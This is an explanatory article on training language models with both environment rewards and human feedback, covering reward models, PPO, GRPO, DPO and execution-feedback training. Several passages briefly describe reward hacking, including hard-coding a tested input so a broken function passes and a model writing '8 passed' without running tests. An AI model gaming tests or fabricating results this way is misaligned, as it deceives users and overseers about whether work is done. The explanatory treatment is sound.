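# Combining environment rewards with human feedback in language model training

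## Human feedback and environment rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, a second network learns from their choices to score new outputs, and training then pushes the model toward outputs with high scores. In reinforcement learning generally, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The reward can also come from a program that checks what the model did, for example by running its code against tests or looking for a flight booking it was asked to make. These are called environment rewards, after the environment in which the model acts, and many current models train on both environment rewards and human feedback.

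A small programming task shows why a developer might want both environment rewards and human feedback. A user gives an assistant a function that should return the median of a list but fails on lists of even length, returning 3 instead of 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4. The assistant edits the function, and a sandbox (an isolated machine for running untrusted code) runs tests on the edit. The user then reads the assistant's explanation of the bug. One reward comes from the tests, and another comes from a prediction of what people would think of the reply.

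### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. This is a different task from helping somebody. Given the faulty median function, a pretrained model might add a second function or the sort of comments that appear under code on a forum, because both are likely continuations.

The standard remedy dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce good responses that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, the labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used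 reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, which had no human labels because the reward model scored the responses.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The labelers were a team of about 40 contractors who agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, not to human values in general.

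*Training Overview*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, describes how recipes after InstructGPT added more data, more rounds and whole stages of training on environment rewards. InstructGPT's components are still recognisable in these recipes, and two formulas cover most of what is needed to follow them.

### Fitting the reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without the reward the environment normally provides, such as the game score. Instead, they showed a person pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which looked better. They found that people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores in some domains, and that comparisons were as useful for learning what people wanted. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's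 interactions was enough, because a learned reward function supplied the reward for the rest. RLHF therefore began as a replacement for environment rewards, meant for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Training on both kinds of reward adds the environment reward back.

To get from comparisons to scores, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the stronger item usually, but not always, wins. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss that training minimises is

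$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives to response $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so it turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person picks $y_c$. That probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.88 when $y_c$ scores 2 higher. The negative logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, but about 2.13 if it trails by 2. The network is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

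The loss depends only on differences between scores. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. A preference reward of 1.3 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a test reward of 1 can mean that every test passed, so anyone adding the two has to account for this difference.

Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every response may be wrong. A labeler looking at two broken repairs of the median function still picks one, probably the one with the clearer explanation, and the reward model learns from that choice. The reward model combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into a single score. Developers also use other AI models as labelers, and the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public. A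 score fitted to AI labels has the same mathematical form, but it is only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

### Reward minus a penalty

With the reward model fixed, training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

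The policy $\pi$ is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. $D$ is the collection of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from $D$ and the policy's responses to them, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term is the KL penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's by averaging $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. A response that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, and the coefficient $\beta$ converts that into units of reward. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the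 less it can change to increase the reward.

The penalty is used because the reward model is an approximation. With enough optimization against it, a policy can find responses that score well but that no labeler would choose, which is one form of reward hacking. Developers have less reason to worry about this when the score comes from checking an answer. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning* that KL penalties have become rarer with the shift toward checkable rewards, and that many training setups omit them entirely.

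### PPO and GRPO

To maximise the objective, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had developed for robotics simulations and games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO relies on the advantage $A$, which is how much better an output scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that output, and a negative one lowers it. To estimate the expected score, PPO trains another network, the value function, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits the size of each change. It usually uses a batch of text for several updates, and after the first update the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote the batch. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the batch was written, and maximises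 $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A\big)$, where "clip" cuts off any value outside the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further brings no more gain from that batch. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score fell from 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 to −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

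A value function is expensive, being typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and takes the group itself as the standard of comparison:

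$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. Every token of output $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The rest is close to PPO, including the clipping, but the KL penalty is part of the training loss instead of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs.

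Suppose the assistant writes eight repairs of the median function, each earning 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing repair has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the tests. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does. Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much weight each prompt gets. A passing repair has an advantage of 1 when four of the eight pass, but about 2.65 when only one does. Lambert describes this as a bias toward prompts on which nearly all outputs fare alike. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division, but this gives less weight to hard prompts, where a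 single success may be the most useful output in the batch.

The formula does not depend on where $r_i$ comes from. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses it with a program that returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier applied it to the scores of a learned reward model. That model was trained on rule-based judgments of whether answers were correct, so a learned score does not always measure human preference.

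### What makes a reward an environment reward

An environment reward is a number computed from what happened when the model acted, such as whether it passed tests, gave a correct final answer or completed a booking. Qualities such as tone, clarity and tact are matters of judgment. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* illustrates the difference with two prompts. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost means weighing how clear, complete and helpful it is, while scoring an answer for the sum of the primes below 20 means extracting the final number and comparing it with 77. A program that makes this kind of comparison is a verifier, and training against a verifier alone is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

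The distinction is between checking a fact and making a judgment, and people and machines can do either. A travel agent who calls the hotel to confirm a reservation is checking a fact, while a neural network that rates politeness is making a judgment. The distinction also doesn't depend on whether actions or text are being evaluated. A program can confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but whether the poem is any good is a matter of judgment.

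The user with the broken median function could get two very different replies that both pass every test. The first rewrites the function as one nested expression full of single-letter names, and its entire explanation is "Fixed." The second is a tidy repair with a careful explanation. Both return 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4, and both get a test reward of 1. GRPO would therefore give them the same advantage, and training on tests alone would not favour the tidy repair, even though the user would find it easier to maintain.

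The explanation in the second reply is courteous and pleasant to read. It correctly says that a list of even length has two middle values and walks through the fix, but the code averages the wrong pair and returns 3.5. Someone who reads the reply without running the code has good reason to prefer it to the first one, and a reward model trained on such choices would probably score it higher. Training on that score alone would reinforce good explanations of code that does not work.

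The two rewards measure different things, so these gaps would remain even if the tests never erred and the reward model predicted readers' choices perfectly, neither of which is true in practice. Both rewards also depend on human decisions, so the environment reward isn't purely objective. People chose the median function as a training task, and they decided whether the median of an empty list should be an error or a blank, and whether a repair that passes seven of eight tests earns partial credit or nothing. Christiano and colleagues turned to human comparisons because simple hand-written reward functions often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what their designers wanted.

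Preference rewards and environment rewards use human judgment at different times. For a preference reward, people compare outputs the model has already written, and a network trained on their choices scores new outputs. For an environment reward, people decide beforehand what will count, and a program applies that decision to every attempt. If they didn't write a test for an empty list, for example, a bug fix that crashes on one earns the same reward as a fix that handles it.

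## Text generation as a Markov decision process

PPO and GRPO both raise the probability of actions that scored better than expected, but neither defines what counts as one action. An action could be a whole reply, a single token, or a command sent to a sandbox that returns output. The choice matters because some results that hold when each action is a whole reply fail once an environment responds unpredictably.

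The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tuple $(S, A, p, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For language models, each attempt starts from a prompt drawn from a collection.

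"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). A photograph of a chessboard nearly meets this condition, but it doesn't show whether the king has already moved, which affects whether castling is legal. Adding the missing fact to the state solves this problem. Language models can do the same with little extra work, because their state can include all the text so far.

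### One prompt and one answer

In the simplest framing, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire reply, and the episode then ends. This is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", where a player pulls a lever, collects a payout and starts again. The context is what the player knows before choosing, which here is the prompt. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes ordinary preference training as a degenerate MDP of this kind, with one step that always ends the episode.

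In the median function example, the state is the user's message, which contains the faulty code. The action is the assistant's whole reply, including the repair and the explanation. The tests run once and the reward model scores the reply once. The episode then ends, so there is no later state for the reply to affect.

Each possible reply is one action in this bandit. Chaudhari and colleagues give the LLaMA models' vocabulary as 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{450}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. Training still works because pretraining has already put most of the probability on a tiny, fairly sensible fraction of them.

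### One token at a time

In the token-level MDP that Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use in *From r to Q*, the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transition is deterministic, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness comes from the policy, which is unusual for reinforcement learning. The reward is typically zero until the last token, which receives the score for the whole reply.

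Suppose the assistant has sorted the list into `s`, set `mid` to half its length, and written `return (s[mid`. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 2.5 if the assistant continues with ` - 1] + s[mid]) / 2` and 3.5 if it continues with `] + s[mid + 1]) / 2`. The token right after `mid` determines which repair the user gets, but it receives no immediate reward because the test result is available only after the assistant has finished the code and the explanation.

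In the lecture slides *RL for Language (Agents)*, Ammanabrolu compares generating text to using a controller with about 100,000 buttons. Go has roughly 250 choices per move, and chess has roughly 35. Developers usually set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 because the reward takes many tokens to arrive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at the 200th token would be worth only about 0.14 at the first, so a policy could raise its return by writing less.

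Researchers disagree about how much the token-level view adds. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that when the state is just the accumulated text and the reward comes only at the end, the sequence of decisions reduces to a contextual bandit. It concludes that GRPO in this setting is equivalent to an on-policy form of filtered supervised fine-tuning, in which a model samples answers and trains on the correct ones. Rafailov and colleagues give the token view more weight. They observe that standard RLHF fits its reward model to whole replies while PPO learns a value for every token, and show that one can extract token-level rewards from a preference-trained policy. These positions are compatible. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final reward, both framings rank complete replies identically, but a training method that estimates the value of partial replies can learn something from the token view that a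 bandit method cannot.

### Turns with an environment

So far the model has written everything after the prompt. An assistant with a sandbox also reads text that it did not write. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, formalise this by turns. At turn $t$ the model takes an action $a_t$, such as a block of reasoning followed by code to run. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the new state is the old history with both attached:

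$$s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad o_t \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

$P$ holds the probabilities of the environment's possible responses, which the model doesn't know in advance.

Now the assistant can run the tests before changing anything. The sandbox returns a report showing that the function gave 3 instead of the expected 2.5. The assistant edits the function and reruns the tests. Seven of eight pass, but the function crashes on an empty list. The assistant handles that case, confirms that all the tests pass, and writes its explanation to the user. The user might reply that an empty list should give a blank instead of an error, which starts another round. The assistant's context contains the test reports, the user's reply, and its own code and explanation, but only the code and explanation are its actions.

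Environments of this kind are often unreliable. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a tool-using model in a simulated back office, where it changed addresses, issued refunds and booked shipments. Sakib deliberately added faults to the tool calls: temporary errors, rate limits, lasting outages, out-of-date records and truncated lists. At a fault rate of 25% per eligible call, about three quarters of the attempts had at least one fault.

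Parts of the environment's state may also be hidden from the model. For example, the sandbox may contain files the assistant never opened, or the user may have a deadline they never mentioned. This setting is called a partially observable MDP. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as a process in which the environment has a true state, the model receives only an observation emitted from that state, and the policy acts on the history of observations and actions. Xiong and colleagues treat that history as the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. The hidden facts then add uncertainty about the next observation.

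### The combined objective

A trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of one attempt. Its probability is a product of factors that belong to the policy and factors that belong to the environment:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $T$ the number of turns. Training on both rewards looks for the policy that maximises

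$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\text{env}}(s_t, a_t) + w\, r_{\text{pref}}(\tau) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The first sum adds up the environment rewards over the turns. The preference reward $r_{\text{pref}}$ scores the interaction as people would judge it, and the weight $w$ converts that score into the environment's units. Choosing $w$ is a separate problem. The objective reduces to standard reinforcement learning when $w = 0$ and there is no KL penalty, and to the RLHF objective when there is no environment reward and only one turn.

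The KL penalty covers only the model's own tokens. The policy and the reference model face the same environment, so the probability of a trajectory under each contains the same factors $P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$. These factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving only the ratio of the models' action probabilities. The expected sum of per-turn penalties therefore equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole trajectories.

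It is easy to write code that treats the environment's text, such as a test report, as the model's own actions, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. Xiong and colleagues note that earlier attempts fed whole multi-turn transcripts into single-turn methods, as though the model had written the tool output itself. This adds a term for how well the policy predicts the sandbox's output, which is unrelated to how the policy acts.

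Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a similar objective, but its second term came from a formatting rule rather than human preferences. They trained Google's Gemma 2 models on simple games, using PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. The reward was the game's payoff, minus 5 whenever the output contained no valid action. They normalised the payoffs so that the 5-point penalty would not dominate.

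### What changes from preference-only training

In ordinary RLHF, the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote before, so Lambert lists the absence of state transitions among RLHF's main departures from standard reinforcement learning. Adding an environment restores these transitions, and an action's value then depends on both its immediate reward and the state it leads to. Suppose a repair passes the tests 80% of the time if the model has read the failure report, but only 40% of the time if it hasn't. Running the tests first earns no immediate reward, but its value is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for editing at once. The one-answer bandit formulation cannot represent this advantage because it has no later turn in which to use the information.

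Early actions can also rule out later options. If the assistant overwrites the only copy of the original file in its first turn, it cannot recover the file later. This problem does not arise in preference-only training on single replies, because each attempt starts from a fresh prompt.

Exploration also becomes slower and riskier. In preference-only RLHF, another sample takes some computation and one pass through the reward model. A sample in an environment might need a new sandbox, a slow test suite or a live website, and on a real booking site a mistaken action could buy a ticket. Yet a policy learns nothing about actions it never takes, and Schmied and colleagues found that language models often leave actions untried. They gave Gemma 2 models ten buttons with unknown payoffs and 50 presses. Even when reasoning step by step, the 27-billion-parameter model tried only 65% of the buttons on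 average, and only 45% when there were twenty buttons. The models settled early on whichever button had done best so far. Training on the environment's rewards increased exploration, but the models still explored less than a good strategy would.

Finally, reward can arrive partway through an episode. Zhang and colleagues define the reward for interactive training as one amount for completing the task, smaller amounts for progress along the way, and zero otherwise. In the repair task, the assistant could earn credit when its second test run passes seven of eight tests, before it has written anything to the user. Deciding how to spread reward over the steps is a separate design problem.

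### Why the closed-form solution fails in a random environment

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It rests on an exact formula for the best policy in the contextual bandit:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

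DPO solves the formula for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two replies to the same prompt, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons as though it were the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss in the token-level MDP. Their derivation requires the transition to be deterministic, because it replaces the value of the next state with a single known number.

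The combined objective looks ready for the same treatment. It is an expected reward minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence between trajectory distributions, so it has the bandit's form with trajectories in place of replies. Writing $R(\tau)$ for the total reward, one might conclude that the best distribution is

$$p^*(\tau) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,\exp\!\big(R(\tau)/\beta\big)$$

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng et al., 2024) uses a formula of this type and models text generation with deterministic transitions, for which the formula is correct. In a random environment, however, no policy can produce $p^*$. The trajectory probability then includes the environment's transition probabilities as well as the policy's action probabilities. The exponential raises the probability of lucky observations along with that of good actions,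 but a policy can change only the action probabilities.

To see how large the error can be, suppose the assistant can either write a cautious patch that always earns a reward of 0.6, or call an outside service that is equally likely to be up, earning 1, or down, earning 0. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$.

The correct calculation averages over the environment first. The call is worth 0.5 and the patch 0.6, so their weights are $e^{5} \approx 148$ and $e^{6} \approx 403$, and the best policy makes the call $148/(148+403)$, or about 27%, of the time. It still takes the inferior option that often because of the KL penalty. Reweighting whole trajectories uses these numbers instead:

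| Trajectory | Probability under the reference policy | $\exp(R/\beta)$ | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, earns 0.6 | 0.50 | 403 | 3.5% |
| Call, service up, earns 1 | 0.25 | 22,026 | 96.5% |
| Call, service down, earns 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.004% |

The call now has about 96% of the probability. In the reweighted distribution the service almost never fails, as if the assistant could choose the service's outcome as well as its own action. The real service still fails half the time, so a policy that makes the call 96% of the time earns about 0.50 on average. The untrained reference policy earns 0.55, and the correct optimum earns about 0.57.

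For longer interactions, Xiong and colleagues give the correct solution by working backwards from the last turn. With a reward only at the end, and with $V_{t+1}$ for the value of the next state under the best policy with the penalty included, an earlier action is worth

$$Q_t(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big], \qquad \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\exp\!\big(Q_t(s_t,a_t)/\beta\big)$$

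The exponential remains, but the average over observations is inside it. Trajectory reweighting replaces that average with $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(V_{t+1}/\beta)]$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this expression gives too much weight to unlikely but favourable transitions. In the example, it values the call at 0.93 instead of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the value would be 0.62, still higher than the patch's.

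This problem predates language-model training. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traced the same risk-seeking behaviour to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics of its environment. The fix is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and optimise only the policy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the result as a KL-regularised control problem. The combined objective already has this form.

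DPO itself never computes the reweighted distribution, so its error takes a different form. Xiong and colleagues show that the reward of a trajectory equals the DPO term, $\beta \sum_t \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a constant for the prompt, plus a luck term

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

which measures how much better the observations turned out than expected. In the example the DPO term and the constant add up to 0.5 for the call, and $C$ is $+0.5$ when the service is up and $-0.5$ when it is down. DPO leaves $C$ out. Take two trajectories in which the assistant made the same call and only the luck differed. The model's own tokens are identical, so the DPO loss treats the pair as an even match whatever the policy's parameters are, even though people who see the outcomes will prefer the one that worked.

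How much this distorts the policy depends on how people choose between trajectories. If they always chose the one with the higher reward, the call would beat the patch half the time, and DPO would leave the policy at 50% instead of 27%. If they chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the same rewards, DPO would end up at about 28%, which is almost right. The 96% therefore shows the error from applying the closed form to trajectories, and not every DPO run would produce it.

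The luck term vanishes in some environments, such as the code interpreter that Xiong and colleagues trained models to use on mathematics problems, where the code determines the output. Their multi-turn DPO is valid there, and their multi-turn preference training raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. The preferences came from checking final answers, so these gains do not measure how well the model matches human taste. For chats, where the observations come from a person, Xiong and colleagues say the loss is biased and suggest estimating the luck term with a learned value function. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) makes the same objection to extending DPO's guarantees to dialogue, since users' next questions can be highly random. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025)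 leaves the environment's tokens out of its multi-turn DPO loss, which is correct but does not remove $C$.

PPO and GRPO do not need the closed form. They sample real outcomes, so the call's average reward over many attempts approaches its true value of 0.5. Luck still adds noise, because GRPO gives a positive advantage to an attempt that succeeded only because the service happened to be working. Sakib defines the luck share as the fraction of reward variance that comes from the environment's random draws. In the example, it is about 49% under the reference policy. One remedy is to give every attempt in a group the same draws, so that they all face the same outages. Sakib tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model under tool faults. Success on noisy tests rose in all three pairs of runs, by an average of 5.1 percentage points, but the experiment missed its preregistered learning-curve target.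 Shared draws are not guaranteed to help in theory either. Sakib constructed a case in which they made rewards easier to compare but more than doubled the variance of the training update.

### A model as policy, reward and transition function

*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a single language model as the policy, the transition function and the reward function of the token-level MDP. The model can carry out transitions without any environment because each one only appends a token. The reward is the log-probability the model gives to each token.

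The practical benefit is that fitting the reward also trains the policy. A person compares replies A and B, and training adjusts the model until $\pi(A)/(\pi(A)+\pi(B))$ matches how often people choose A. Xu and colleagues designed this method, Inclusive Learning From Human Feedback, to preserve the spread of opinion in a population, whereas the best policy in a bandit without a penalty can put all its probability on the most popular answer.

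One illustration used a single prompt with two possible one-token answers. People preferred the second answer one third of the time, but the pretrained model gave it a probability of only 23%. A basic reinforcement learning method lowered that probability further. A stronger KL penalty could only keep it near 23%, while the new method recovered the correct one third. A further experiment used longer sequences, but still with only two possible tokens and simulated human choices, so the evidence for full-sized models is weak.

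Human comparisons fit into this scheme because they arrive after the reply is complete. Feedback during the interaction does not fit, because the model can append its own tokens but cannot determine what the sandbox will print. The model's log-probabilities change with every training update, but a function that averages the wrong pair returns 3.5 regardless of them. The model can write "8 passed" itself, since that text is likely to follow a test command. If it does so without running the tests, the history contains a false report, and the assistant will probably tell the user that the function works.

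## How an environment turns text into a reward

A model can write "8 passed" without running any tests, so a reward for working code has to come from a program outside the model. This program parses the model's output to find the part it can act on, executes that part, records the result and converts it into a number. An error at any step can change the reward. If the model repairs the median function correctly but forgets the marks that show where its code begins and ends, the parser finds nothing to run, and the correct repair gets no more reward than a broken one.

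### From output to number

Code with tests is the simplest example. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama models on competitive programming problems and asked for Python code in a block marked by triple backticks. A sandbox ran the code on each test input, with a limit of ten seconds and one gigabyte of memory per test unless the problem had its own limits. A test could end in a correct output, a wrong output, a crash, a timeout or a memory failure, and the score depended on whether every test gave the correct output.

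Checking a final answer in mathematics takes some algebra but usually no sandbox. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical procedure, in which the checker converts the answer into a structured form such as a symbolic expression, simplifies it and compares it with a reference answer. The conversion matters because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings.

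In a search task, the environment responds before the model has finished generating. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the model completed a search query, generation paused while a retrieval program added five passages to the context. The model could then search again or answer. A function compared the final answer with the reference answers, and the searches themselves received no reward.

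For a web task such as booking a flight, the parser turns the model's text into a click or a form entry, a browser carries it out, and the new page becomes the observation. The score can come from the airline's records, so the model gets no reward for writing "Your flight is booked" unless a booking exists for the right passenger and date. In a text game, the model writes "open the chest", and the game updates its state, prints a description and perhaps awards points. The designer also has to decide what happens when the parser finds no valid action, as Schmied and colleagues did with their 5-point penalty.

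### Feedback and reward

*Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "feedback" for any message that an outside person or program passes back to a language model, including a score. For training, it is more useful to limit the word to text that enters the model's context, where the model can read and respond to it. The reward is a number that goes to the training algorithm. The model never sees the reward, which affects behaviour only by changing the model's parameters.

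In the median example, "expected 2.5, got 3" is feedback, and the 1 or 0 for the finished repair is the reward. After training, users can still run the assistant in a sandbox that returns test reports, but nobody needs to compute a reward.

One test run could supply both the feedback the assistant reads and the reward, but this creates a shortcut. Once a test report has shown that the list 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 2.5, the assistant can add a line that returns 2.5 for exactly that list. The test then passes, although the function still fails on every other list of even length.

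### RLEF: learning to use test reports

Gehring and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF), avoids this shortcut with two sets of tests. The model writes a program, and the sandbox runs it on a few public tests. If any fail, the model reads the failed inputs, the expected and actual outputs and any error message, and tries again, up to three attempts in all. The episode ends when the public tests pass or the attempts run out. The sandbox then runs the last program on private tests, whose results the model never reads. The reward at each turn is

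$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the episode ends and all tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{if the episode ends and any test fails} \\ -0.2 & \text{if } a_t \text{ contains no valid code} \end{cases}$$

minus a KL penalty. Gehring and colleagues added the −0.2 after early runs in which models wrote invalid code before their last attempt. They trained with PPO on about 12,700 problems from a collection called CodeContests. The larger model needed 2,304 graphics processors for roughly 20 hours.

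On 165 CodeContests test problems, the share solved within three attempts rose from 10.5% to 16.0% for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the one with 70 billion. The best earlier system in the comparison, which ran GPT-4 through a hand-built sequence of planning and testing steps, solved 29% by submitting 5 out of 100 programs. With a budget of 100 programs and 10 submissions, the larger Llama model's gain shrank to about four percentage points. That model also improved on two sets of simpler problems outside its training data, from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+.

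These gains could have come from better first attempts, more varied attempts or use of the reports. Before training, the reports were nearly useless. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 11.8% of the problems with three independent programs but only 10.5% when it could read a report of the test results between attempts, and it often submitted the same program again. After training, it solved 9.7% with independent programs and 16.0% with reports. The larger model improved in both settings, to 30.3% and 40.1%, so part of its gain came from writing better programs even without reports.

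Gehring and colleagues also gave the trained models reports from wrong solutions to unrelated problems. The models then repaired far fewer programs, and a single run was less likely to end in a correct program. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded hardly changed, which suggests that the models fell back on trying a variety of solutions when they had no reports on their own programs.

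In another experiment, they withheld the reports during training and wrote only "Give it another try". The 8-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the validation problems and 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 17.2% and 16.0% for full RLEF. Nearly all of the test gain disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because the model without reports always made three attempts, whereas RLEF stopped once the public tests passed. Still, together with the experiment with unrelated reports, it is good evidence that the trained models use the feedback. All of these scores measure only whether the programs work.

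### What changed after RLEF

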